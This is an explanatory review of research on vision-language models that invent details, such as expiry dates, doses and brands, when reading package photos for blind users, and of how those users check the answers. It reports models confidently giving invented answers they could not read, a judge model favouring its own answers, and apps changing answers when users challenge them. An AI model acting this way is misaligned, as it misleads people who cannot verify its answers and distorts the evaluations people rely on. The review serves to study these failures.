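### Why tests of invented objects don't help

Early research on hallucination in image descriptions was mostly about objects. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects a caption mentions with those people have recorded in the picture. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that aren't there, and another gives the share of sentences with at least one such object. A caption with an invented date can get a perfect score, because CHAIR only checks a list of objects, which doesn't include dates.

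POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a chair in the picture. The version that He and Chen describe has 9,000 questions in three groups, which differ in how absent objects are chosen. The first group uses random objects, the second uses common objects, and the third uses objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture. The third group tests the language prior most directly, since a model shown a table may predict a chair.

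POPE's labels contain errors, and *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting them changed the ranking of models considerably. Many models also already scored above 90 percent on both the "yes" and the "no" questions, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Even with perfect labels, POPE would not measure invented dates. Its yes-or-no questions supply the content, so the model never has to produce a date. Asking "Is the best-before date 14 March?" wouldn't solve this, because a model can correctly say no without reading anything. The tester also can't know in advance which false date the model would have given. POPE also has no unanswerable questions.

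He and Chen's results support this. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 86 on POPE but declined to answer only 13 percent of their unanswerable questions. After they trained it to decline, it chose correctly between answering and declining on 86 percent of questions, up from 57 percent, while its POPE score changed by only 0.2 points.

### Character error rate

For OCR, the usual measure is the character error rate. Software lines up the model's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance. The rate is

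CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted characters, D the number of missing ones, I the number of extra ones, and N the length of the correct transcript. The word error rate does the same with whole words.

This formula gives every character the same weight. On a label with 200 characters, reading "14 MAR" as "19 MAR" is one substitution, an error rate of 0.5 percent, while three harmless spelling mistakes in the ingredients give 1.5 percent. An honest answer can also score worse than an invented one. If the date is unreadable and the correct transcript omits it, an invented "14 MAR" adds six characters, or 3 percent. Writing "[ilegible]", Spanish for "illegible", adds ten characters, or 5 percent, unless the tester removes such markers before scoring.

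Gardella and colleagues asked for that marker in their July 2026 study of the Uruguayan archive, which covered 175 pages scanned from microfilm. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72 percent, compared with 5.74 percent for docTR, the best conventional program. But docTR had a lower mean error rate, 10.23 percent to Qwen's 11.17. Qwen transcribed most pages very well but failed badly on a few, which raised its mean but had little effect on its median.

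The inventions are harder to spot in either number. Where the film was too damaged to read, most of the models that Gardella and colleagues show wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different words for the same spot. In lists of names, models added people who weren't on the page, even where the print was clear. They also replaced names and countries with different ones, mostly in legible passages. The results read fluently, and a swapped name changes only a few characters on a full page. The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it shows that a low error rate can hide inventions, but not how many. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking the names, dates and identifiers on each page and scoring those separately, which would suit food labels too.

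A low error rate on clean pages also doesn't predict how a model handles difficult ones. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35 percent of words wrong on unaltered English pages. Scrambling some words raised the error rate on the unscrambled words to about 1.2 times its earlier level for Gemini and to roughly six times or more for Qwen.

### Sorting mistakes on receipts

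A list of mistakes is more useful if it separates inventions from misreadings. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) tried this in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*. They had GPT-4o and an open model called ARIA extract five fields, including the date, from 3,000 photographs and scans of Swedish receipts, then sorted the mistakes into three groups. In identification mistakes, the model fails to find the requested information. In presentation mistakes, it finds the information but gets a character or two wrong. The last group, "skewed training data", contains words and numbers that are clearly not misreadings and seem to come from the model's training data.

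| Mistakes in the date | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 6 | 10 |
| Presentation | 75 | 271 |
| Skewed training data | 2 | 110 |

Almost all of GPT-4o's wrong dates were misreadings, while more than a quarter of ARIA's looked like inventions. However, 94 of GPT-4o's 351 mistakes in company registration numbers also looked like inventions. Sharper photographs might reduce misreadings, but there is less reason to expect them to reduce inventions.

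The study can't give an invention rate, though. Pelgrom and Grahn removed every case where the answer key had no entry, so they never counted a date invented for a receipt that had none. They also counted blank answers as identification mistakes. ARIA left the registration number blank 1,845 times, and the study doesn't separate sensible refusals from failures to find a legible number.

Software could not easily do the sorting either. On a measure of string similarity, all identification mistakes were less than 60 percent similar to the correct answer, and all presentation mistakes were at least 60 percent similar. But most of the apparent inventions were also above 60 percent. An invented date has the same format as a real one and often shares the year, so it looks like a small mistake.

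Automatic comparison with an answer key also produced many false alarms. Of the 1,133 answers from GPT-4o that didn't match the key, Pelgrom and Grahn removed 489 because they were acceptable, such as a company name with "AB" (the Swedish equivalent of "Ltd") added. For dates, they removed 39 of 122. Without this check, GPT-4o would have seemed to make about three-quarters more mistakes than it did.

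### How far human coders agree

People who check answers by hand often disagree about what to mark as an error. Ehsan and colleagues found that 80 to 86 percent of the marked characters, depending on the language, had been marked by only one of three annotators. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 74.7 percent of the answers in the English training part of the data from Mickus and colleagues contain at least one marked error, but this figure pools the marks of several annotators. Requiring two annotators to agree on an error would probably give a much lower rate.

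Annotators disagreed partly about where an error ends. When a model named the wrong object but described its colour correctly, some annotators marked the colour as an error too. Others marked correct place names that nobody could confirm from the picture. Mickus and colleagues found that annotators agreed least on randomly chosen model answers and most on errors that people had written on purpose. Tests built from deliberate errors may therefore make annotation seem easier than it is.

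Coders agree much more when they judge a whole answer. For *ClinHallu* (2026), two people with medical backgrounds labelled answers about medical images and agreed on whether the answer was correct in 96 percent of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 for correctness and between 0.82 and 0.86 for three kinds of hallucination.

Coders should rarely disagree about whether an answer says 14 March. It is harder to judge whether a smeared date in the image is legible, and a coder who has just read "14 March" in an answer may start to see a 14 in the smear. It is safer to have coders write down what they can read in the image before they see any model's answer.

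### Models as judges

Because human coding is slow and expensive, many researchers have a model do it. Some checks support this practice. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97 percent of 200 sampled answers. In *ClinHallu*, the automatic judge agreed with the human coders 94 percent of the time about whether an answer was correct, almost as often as the coders agreed with each other.

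A judge that is right 94 percent of the time may still not be accurate enough if inventions are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 answers contain an invention, and the judge misclassifies 6 percent of the answers with inventions and 6 percent of those without. It will flag nearly all of the 5 inventions but also about 6 of the 95 sound answers, so the reported rate will be about twice the true one.

Other tests are much less favourable. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of answers meant for blind and low-vision users. They planted one of twelve kinds of failure in a correct answer about a video and let the judge name up to two kinds. The best judge, GPT-5.4, included the right kind 52.6 percent of the time. It also struggled with the easier task of choosing between the correct answer and a damaged copy, without having to name the failure. It chose the correct answer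 in both orders of presentation only 65 percent of the time.

GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94 percent of pairs. Some of its answers may have been better, but using it to grade itself would still be unwise. MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the longer of two answers with the same meaning 80 percent of the time.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, likewise found that judges missed some kinds of planted errors more than half the time, and often overlooked content that contradicted the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes how judges tend to favour the more informative answer while paying little attention to the picture. This bias is worrying when counting invented details, because "14 March" is more informative than "I can't read the date", even if the date is invented.

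Using several judges helps less than it might seem. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) used three to evaluate answers about aerial and satellite images. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of the three about 95 percent of the time, but its own vote counted toward that majority. The judges generally agreed less with people, which the paper attributes to borderline cases with weak evidence. A blurred date is such a case. If the judges share a language prior, they may all accept the same invented date.

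Judging answers is easier if the judge doesn't have to read the photograph. People can record in advance whether each date is legible and what it says. A model then only has to decide whether a response matches that record, differs from it or declines to give a date. He and Chen used a model in a similarly limited way, to label each response as an answer or a refusal.

### Test photographs in the training data

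A model's training data may include the test material. VizWiz has been public since 2018, and He and Chen trained on 1,703 unanswerable questions from its training set. POPE and UNK-VQA reuse pictures from MS-COCO, a widely used public collection. A model trained on a test photograph and its answer can reproduce the right date, or the expected response of "unanswerable" to a particular blurry picture, without reading the image. Either would make its measured invention rate lower than its rate on new photographs.

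Asking the questions without the pictures partly checks whether a model has memorised the answers. Ahmed and colleagues found low TextVQA scores this way, which suggests that the models hadn't memorised many answers they could recall from the question alone. They could still have memorised answers that they recall only when shown the picture. New photographs are a more reliable check, and food packages are convenient subjects. A model may know a product's brand and ingredients from thousands of pictures on the web, but an older model can't have seen the date on a carton bought this week.

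## How often it happens with photographs of packages and labels

All 20 participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues were experienced users of apps such as Seeing AI, and the researchers' app worked in much the same way. A participant took a photograph, got a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. The app ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the photographs were taken between October and December 2024, so the model can't have been trained on them. Over two weeks the participants produced 551 diary entries, and the researchers checked the app's output against the pictures.

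In 91.8 percent of entries, the researchers found visual evidence for every detail in the description, and only four descriptions contained more than one unsupported detail. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photograph.

| | All answerable questions | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|
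| Asked | 549 | 156 |
| Fully or partly answered, nothing false | 346 | 64 |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 | 54 |
| Declined | 59 | 28 |
| Question ignored or no response | 22 | 10 |

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that 22.2 percent of the replies contained false information, as did 34.6 percent of the replies about text. Both percentages include refusals and technical failures in the total. Of the 118 answers the app did give to questions about text, 54 (46 percent) contained something false, compared with 19 percent of its answers to all other kinds of question.

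The app often gave participants wrong numbers, including cooking times, oven temperatures, portion sizes and medicine doses, such as 100 mg in place of 200 mg. These errors are hard to notice, and the trust ratings suggest that participants often missed them. Participants rated 446 entries and gave only 26 a trust score of 1 or 2 out of 5. They typically gave a low score because they had acted on the answer or asked a sighted person. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it. The app's answer was no, but a friend nearby saw some.

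These figures come from few questions and few participants. If the 156 text questions were independent, sampling error alone would put the 34.6 percent between about 27 and 42 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because they aren't independent, since one participant contributed 62 diary entries and another only 5. The researchers also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have kept some questions about medicines out of the study.

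### Questions the photograph could not answer

The 34.6 percent is the share of false answers to questions whose answers the researchers could find in the photograph. It includes misreadings, such as 100 mg for a legible 200 mg, so it isn't a rate of invention. Some of the 54 false answers may also contain inventions, such as a cooking time from a part of the package that wasn't in the picture, but the study doesn't separate these from misreadings.

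In the other 77 questions, about 12 percent of the total, the photograph was too blurred, too close or missing something the answer depended on. A milk carton with its date out of frame would be one example. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues left these questions out of the correctness figures, so the study does not show how often the app gave confident answers about unreadable text.

Because of the missing figures, the share of the app's 626 replies that contained something false could be anywhere from 19 percent (122 replies), if it declined all 77 questions, to 32 percent (199 replies), if it invented an answer to every one. Not all of the 77 questions were about text. One example in the study is about what emotion a cat is feeling.

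### Naming products

A much larger test concerns identifying products, which is easier to do from a photograph than finding their dates. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States, in March 2025. The survey asked which tasks they would mostly or always do with AI alone, without a sighted person's help. Of the 86, 59 would do so for reading food labels, 39 for medication labels, 32 for allergens and 23 for expiry dates, or 26.7 percent (the paper prints 27.6). So people are more cautious about dates than about labels in general, but a quarter would still rely mainly on AI for dates.

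The respondents also rated how often they met different kinds of error, from 1 for "never" to 6 for "very frequently". Missing information was the most common, averaging 3.82. Completely made-up descriptions averaged 2.66, between "very rarely" and "rarely". But respondents could only rate the inventions they noticed, and more than half rarely or never checked a product description with someone sighted. One respondent, whose husband was very allergic to peaches, reported that an app had identified a can of pears as peaches.

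Garg and colleagues took product photographs from VizWiz and kept only those that at least three of five crowd workers could describe. This left 729 photographs without flaws and 1,130 that were blurred, badly framed, rotated or flawed in some other way. Four researchers spent more than three months recording the product, brand and variety in each, such as light red kidney beans from Great Value. They then had four models describe every photograph and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

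| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
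| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Sighted people could identify every one of these products, so the information was in the pictures. Of the flawed photographs, 59 percent had several flaws.

Garg and colleagues estimated the effect of each flaw with a logistic regression, which works with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer by 94 percent, bad framing by 92 percent and rotation by 87 percent. Accuracy fell by less than the odds did. On a photograph without flaws the model's odds were about 61 to 1, or 98 percent correct, and blur reduced them to a little under 4 to 1, or 79 percent correct. The most harmful flaw was blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, bad framing for Gemini and rotation for Molmo.

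A second flaw reduced accuracy less than the first. If the effects of blur and bad framing on the odds multiplied, GPT-4.1 would have been right about 24 percent of the time on photographs with both, but it was right 71 percent of the time. Garg and colleagues think that once a picture is bad enough, further damage matters little. The selection of photographs may also contribute, because crowd workers were more likely to fail on pictures with two severe flaws, and the pictures they failed on were left out of the test.

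### How many of the wrong names were invented

GPT-4.1 described a quarter of the flawed photographs incorrectly, but that isn't the share with invented details either. A description that called the kidney beans "a can of beans" and left out the brand would have been marked wrong despite containing nothing invented. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which did little to encourage them to report when they couldn't read a name.

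Some of the published examples are clear inventions. In a badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 identified the drink as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models all said Pepsi. The models had evidently read the "zero", recognised a case of soft drinks and supplied a brand that often goes with both. Molmo described the rotated lid of a lemon tea capsule as a box of Land O'Lakes butter and quoted about a dozen phrases that were not on the lid, including the manufacturer's Minnesota postcode.

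A description could also count as correct and still contain a false number. For one box of granola bars, GPT-4.1 reported five bars of 1.25 ounces each, or 6.25 ounces in total, while Gemini reported five bars and 4.4 ounces. At least one of those weights is wrong. The researchers marked GPT-4.1's description correct because it had the right product, brand and variety, and Gemini's incorrect because it named the wrong brand.

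Reading a date should be harder than naming a product from the same photograph, because dates are printed smaller than brand names and can't be guessed from the colours of the box, as a product sometimes may be. The 98.5 percent is therefore probably too high for dates, even on good photographs. Garg and colleagues couldn't reliably record expiry dates or ingredient lists from the pictures, although they knew that blind users wanted both. If sighted researchers couldn't read the dates, many of these photographs presumably don't show a legible one.

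Accuracy on curved packaging depends heavily on the task. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, read every word of printed material such as magazines but only 13 percent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. In the test by Garg and colleagues, cans and bottles were no harder to name than flat packages, and GPT-4.1 named the product correctly in 98.8 percent of the flawless photographs with rounded labels. GPT-4.1 is newer, which explains some of the difference, but the task also required only the large print facing the camera. Someone who wants the dosage instructions needs the small print that curves away from it.

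Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, lowered the odds of naming a product correctly by 44 percent across the four models. Garg and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the text and ignore everything else. Molmo, for example, read "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and called it Horizon Organic, a brand with a completely different design.

### Medicine boxes and nutrition tables

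Photographs of medicines are often worse than the diary study suggests. Only 46 percent of 265 medicine packages photographed by VizWiz users were legible, according to an analysis by Davis and others that Garg and colleagues cite. A person may still recognise a box by its design when the dose is unreadable, but a model that always gives a dose would have to invent it for many of the other 54 percent. These photographs are years old and phone cameras have improved since, so the illegible share may be lower today.

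Trained photographers help, but only up to a point. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used 3,929 photographs of 442 South African food products, about nine per product, taken by trained staff in 2023. The task was to decide whether a product would need a warning about sugar, saturated fat, sodium or sweeteners under a draft regulation. The test covered 60 products for which a person could make that decision. Conventional OCR with fixed rules reached a decision for 31 of them and was right about 30. It classed the evidence for the other 29 as missing, unclear or contradictory.

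When Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, rechecked the unclear parts, the system reached a decision for 39 products, and 38 of those decisions (97 percent) were correct. But when Nagayi and colleagues checked the individual details the model had supplied, they found incorrect nutrition values and ingredients.

A model can misread a number on a label and still be right about whether the food needs a warning, because that decision depends on thresholds. A solid food with added sugar needs a warning if it contains more than 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If the label lists 35 grams and the model reads 25, the warning is still correct, but someone with diabetes who asks how much sugar is in the food gets the wrong number. High accuracy on warning decisions is therefore weak evidence that the model would give users the correct amounts.

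### Parcels, book titles and rotten food

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 106 people with visual impairments, 87 percent of whom used AI for visual help or would consider it. Inaccurate answers were a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to check the answers they got.

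The researchers then tested twelve openly available models on several tasks. On questions from VizWiz, nine scored between 40 and 76 percent. The two best, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, had been trained on VizWiz questions, and the best of the others scored 65 percent. These scores don't measure how many of the failures were inventions.

The paper gives an example of each kind of failure. In one, a blind person's video shows a parcel, and the question is what is written on it. The video doesn't contain enough information to answer, but a model answered "Amazon", a guess that would often be right for parcels in general. In the other, a model correctly read the title of a book, *Dog Years*, when the question was in English, but replied that the question couldn't be answered when it was asked in Greek about the same photograph. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the photograph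 is bad. Across 500 questions that the researchers translated into 34 languages, the nine models' scores fell to between 17 and 45 percent.

Some people would ask about the food itself instead of the date. *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support* (Hansen, Setia and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 120 photographs of fresh and rotten food with the question "Is this safe to eat?". ChatGPT-4 Vision and Gemini 1.5 Flash were both right 84 percent of the time. But ChatGPT called only one of the 60 rotten items safe and gave no definite answer for 17 photographs, while Gemini called 12 rotten items safe and gave no definite answer for 4 photographs. VisPercep, the most accurate system at 87.5 percent, always gave a definite answer and called 13 rotten items safe.

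The gap was even wider on 352 time-lapse pictures of food going off, where the researchers compared the answers with the majority view of five people. ChatGPT wrongly called the food safe 14 times and VisPercep 96 times, although both were about 71 percent accurate.

These mistakes, such as answering "yes, it's safe", are errors of judgement rather than invented details like a made-up date. They still show that an accuracy figure gives little information about the answers that could hurt someone.

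### Newer models

All these studies except the South African one tested models that are old by the standards of December 2026. Current models make far fewer mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try.

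Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and also measured whether a model was consistently right across the variants and across repeated tries. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent. The highest score was 92.4 percent, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Consistency matters for labels because the same person asks the same kind of question repeatedly. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four packages in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

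Visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers in this exam, and longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. The best models made few errors, however, and the questions were harder for models than ordinary ones because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The exam results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model misreads labels.

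Reading text (OCR) is still among the difficulties for models on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 items covering 21 visual abilities, although GPT-6 Astra came first or joint first in 14 of those abilities. Before an update added GPT-6 Astra's results, all eight models had failed 461 of the items, or 16 percent, in all three runs.

Both tests suggest that a current model would probably misread fewer labels than GPT-4o did in the diary study. They are weaker evidence about how often it would invent details, because most of their questions can be answered from the picture, and invention depends on what a model does when the answer isn't there. The Claude and Gemini models in Vohra and Xu's test differed greatly in how they handled such cases, so a blind user's risk of hearing an invented date may depend more on which company's model the app uses than on how recent the model is.

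### Expiry dates

No published study seems to count invented expiry dates on their own. The best substitute is a rough estimate of the share of all questions about dates that get an invented answer. It is calculated by multiplying the share of photographs in which the date can't be read by how often a model gives a date for such a photograph anyway.

There are three possible estimates of the share of unreadable photographs: 12 percent of questions in the diary study had no answer in the picture, 29 percent had none in VizWiz, and 54 percent of the medicine packages were illegible. Ahmed and colleagues, using human labels, found a 39 percent rate of unsupported answers for one small open model. The commercial models that He and Chen tested failed to decline 84 percent of unanswerable questions when the prompt didn't mention that they could decline.

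| Photographs without a readable answer | Model answers 39% of them | Model answers 84% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5 inventions per 100 questions | 10 |
| 29% | 11 | 24 |
| 54% | 21 | 45 |

The estimates run from one question in twenty to almost half, and none of the inputs comes from expiry dates. Manufacturers print dates small and often put them on a lid or a base, so the share of unreadable photographs could be higher than in any of these rows. But someone who wants the date may turn the package and try again. When Vohra and Xu offered a way to decline, the worst of the Claude models gave a confident wrong answer for 9 percent of the unreadable photographs. At that rate, a model would produce about 5 invented answers per 100 questions even in the bottom row.

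## How users check an answer they cannot see for themselves

When an app answers "The best-before date is 14 March", a blind user can do a plausibility check, comparing the answer with what they already know or can sense. They can also ask again, take another photograph or ask a sighted person. Most of what researchers know about these checks comes from interviews. Alharbi and colleagues conducted theirs in autumn 2023. Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people in early 2024 for *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024), and Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 later that year for *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025). Many participants used Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes photographs with a model from OpenAI.

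Users don't check every answer. The people Adnin and Das interviewed agreed that it wasn't safe to rely fully on AI for decisions about money or health, including those involving food expiry dates. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed only six people. One would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. Checking also takes time. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The typical conversation took three turns, but some took as many as 21, often because the user needed several attempts to take a usable photograph or had to clear up an ambiguous answer.

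### Knowledge, touch and sound

One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed tried Be My AI in a bar, and the app listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant's theory was that the app had found one tequila, expected another next to it and made up the name, which fairly describes the effect of a language prior. The participant caught the error because they knew the bar well, but a first-time visitor would have had no reason to doubt a list of popular brands.

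In other documented cases, users relied on specific knowledge to catch errors. Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025). Because one user knew her own home, she noticed that the app had wrongly described the objects next to her dogs. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant caught a measurement error because they knew the subject. The app had not indicated any uncertainty.

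Touch and sound work well for identifying objects. When an app described an item as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", one participant felt the cellophane and knew it was a three-pack of corn on the cob. Another could more or less tell beans from tomatoes by shaking the can. Tang and colleagues interviewed someone who had almost microwaved a package that Seeing AI had called a hot pie before discovering that it was macaroni and cheese.

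A date is harder to check by touch, because ink on a carton feels the same whatever the date is. In the closest documented case, a school employee asked Be My AI to read the extension on their work phone, then called it to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor instead. Alharbi and colleagues don't establish whether the app misread the number or invented it, but the call showed that it was wrong. There is no equivalent test for a best-before date. Touch can confirm that the object is a milk carton, but this may lead the user to trust the date in the same description more than they should.

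A plausibility check can also lead users to doubt the wrong detail. Adnin and Das sent participants a photograph of a person with a white cane and a dog. Be My AI called the animal a guide dog and said it appeared to be a Rottweiler. Three participants doubted the breed, and one explained that Rottweilers aren't generally used as guide dogs. They were right that the two details fitted badly together, but the unsupported detail was "guide dog", since the dog wore no harness and nothing else in the picture showed that it was one. Similarly, if an app reports a date six months away on a carton of milk, the date may be wrong, or the milk may be long-life.

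Some implausible answers are true. Be My AI told a participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues that there was a vending machine in the staff room. The participant had worked in several schools and had never come across one in a staff lounge, so they asked a colleague, who confirmed it was there.

### Checking a date

A user who cannot see the date on a food package can test the answer by checking whether the day exists, whether the format suits the country, and whether the date fits the time of purchase and the food's shelf life.

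The first test, whether the date exists, catches very few invented dates. Of the 372 ways to combine a month with a day from 1 to 31, 365 are real dates in an ordinary year. A model that picked the day and month at random would name an impossible date less than 2 percent of the time, and a model that has learned from real dates should do so even more rarely. The test is more likely to catch a misreading, such as 30 February for 20 February.

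A date written only in numbers can be ambiguous if the order of day and month is unclear. "25/03" can only mean 25 March, but 132 days of the year are ambiguous in the same way as the "10/01" on the paperwork that Seeing AI read. A user can ask the app to read out the characters exactly as printed. The time of purchase often shows which date is meant. If someone bought fresh milk in Britain on 3 January, "10/01" means 10 January, since fresh milk is expected to last about a week.

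Shelf life is the most useful of the three tests. For fresh milk bought on 5 March, an expiry date of 14 March is believable, but 14 September is not. No study seems to have measured how many invented dates this test catches, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an app gives 100 dates, of which 30 are invented. The test misses 24 of the invented dates because they fall within the range the user expects. It also wrongly flags 2 of the 70 true dates, which look implausible because the food has expired.

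| | Looks plausible | Looks implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented date | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| True date | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

A user who rejects every implausible date keeps 92, of which 24 are invented. This lowers the share of invented dates only from 30 to 26 percent, and it throws out the two warnings about expired food, which were the most important answers. Treating an implausible date as a reason to look again would be better. In this example, the user would find both expired packages by rechecking just eight.

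The test would work far better if models invented dates at random. If the 30 invented dates were spread evenly over the year and the user accepted only a ten-day range, about one would pass, leaving one invention among the 69 accepted dates. But a model's language prior favours the dates that usually appear on such food, and the user judges the answer by the same regularities. The more a model has learned about milk, the less likely its invented dates are to sound wrong. A wrong year might still reveal an invention if the model doesn't have today's date, but an app that supplies the date removes that clue.

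### Asking again

Some of the people Adnin and Das interviewed repeated a question later or in a new chat to see whether the answer changed. A new chat is the better choice because in the old one, the model predicts its second answer from text that includes the first.

Agreement can be misleading even in a new chat. In the earlier example of the tin with a smudged year, the model gave 2028 a 67 percent probability and 2023 a 28 percent probability. Suppose the year on the tin is 2023, and the model picks its answer at random according to those probabilities. Three new chats would all produce 2028 about 30 percent of the time and all produce 2023 only 2 percent of the time. If the model always gave its most probable answer, the user would get 2028 every time. The repeated answers come from the same photograph and the same prior, so they can't count as three separate readings.

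Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. If a user asks for the date in an image in three separate chats and gets three different days, the model probably did not read the date. Software can automate this comparison, but a person can also do it on a phone.

Some errors persist however often the user asks. In the photograph with the dog, Be My AI consistently swapped the cane and the lead between the person's hands. A blind member of the team led by Tang tested the app on a radiator panel, switching its buttons on and off and rewording his questions to see whether the answers would reflect the changes and stay consistent. When he later checked with his partner, he learned that the app had kept giving details that didn't match the panel, such as a green power button when the button was unlit. He called this a turning point in his trust in the app.

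Users also challenge answers directly. One participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues asked, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", and the app changed its answer to maroon. Another user, interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues, asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was actually a white cane. It was, but the app kept answering "hiking pole". This user already knew the right answer, so the failed challenge did no harm. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction, because a question that implies doubt may also cause a model to change a correct answer.

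Asking for evidence is more useful than asking "Are you sure?". When one of the people Adnin and Das interviewed asked whether the dog was really a Rottweiler, the app confidently confirmed it. He then wrote, "Prove to me that it's a guide dog", and the app replied that this was an assumption based on the white cane. For the date on a milk carton, a user could ask which characters are visible and where they are on the carton. A model that has invented a date can also invent its location, but the user has something more to check.

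### Trying another app

A second app can expose an error, but it may not show which answer is right. When one person photographed a room, TapTapSee and Seeing AI disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat, and the user had no way to choose between them.

If the apps agree, the user needs to know whether they run on different models. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) note in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* that Be My AI ran on GPT-4o, which was also available in ChatGPT, so anyone who checked one against the other could have been asking the same model twice. Models from different companies can also share an error, because they have learned from similar pictures and text. In the test by Garg and colleagues, a majority vote among the four models would have misidentified the case of Sprite Zero as Pepsi. Nobody seems to have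 measured how often models agree on an invented date.

A barcode provides more independent evidence. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans a can's barcode first and, if the scan identifies beans, checks whether the AI also describes the can as beans. This can check the product but not the date, because an ordinary retail barcode is the same on every can of those beans.

### Taking another photograph

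Another participant in that study takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it comes back as "bottle" three times. Unlike a repeated question, a new photograph can add evidence, but only if it shows something new. If the date is on the top fold of the carton, more pictures of the side won't show it.

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, observed what 12 blind and low-vision people did when an app answered "Don't know". By far the most common response, with 119 cases, was to turn the object so that a different side faced the camera. Someone looking for the date on a carton should do the same. However, these participants turned the object because the app had told them it couldn't recognise anything, and a user who hears "14 March" gets no such prompt.

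When a description is wrong, users often blame their own photography. This was the first reaction of everyone Adnin and Das interviewed. One person suggested that the cane and lead might have been swapped because the upload flipped the picture, which it hadn't. A participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues said, "It's garbage in, garbage out." The researchers call this tendency a self-blame bias and argue that it protects the model from scrutiny.

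The users have a point, since blur and bad framing do make models much less accurate. But while a bad photograph can explain why the app couldn't read the date, it doesn't explain why the app gave one anyway. Blaming the photograph also leaves the user with the task of taking a better one, which may be hard to do alone. Be My AI told one of Xie and colleagues' interviewees that her picture was blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how.

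### Asking a sighted person

When an AI is "acting weird" with documents or money, one participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues stops using it and calls a human volunteer. A woman interviewed by Xie and colleagues looked for an object that Be My AI had reported behind her and found nothing. She then asked someone else, who confirmed that there was nothing behind her in the picture.

Participants told Tang and colleagues that the quality of human help varies, and that it takes effort to bring in a stranger after spending time with an AI tool. Some people ask for help only when it's convenient, such as one who checks the colour of a shirt with the driver who comes to pick them up.

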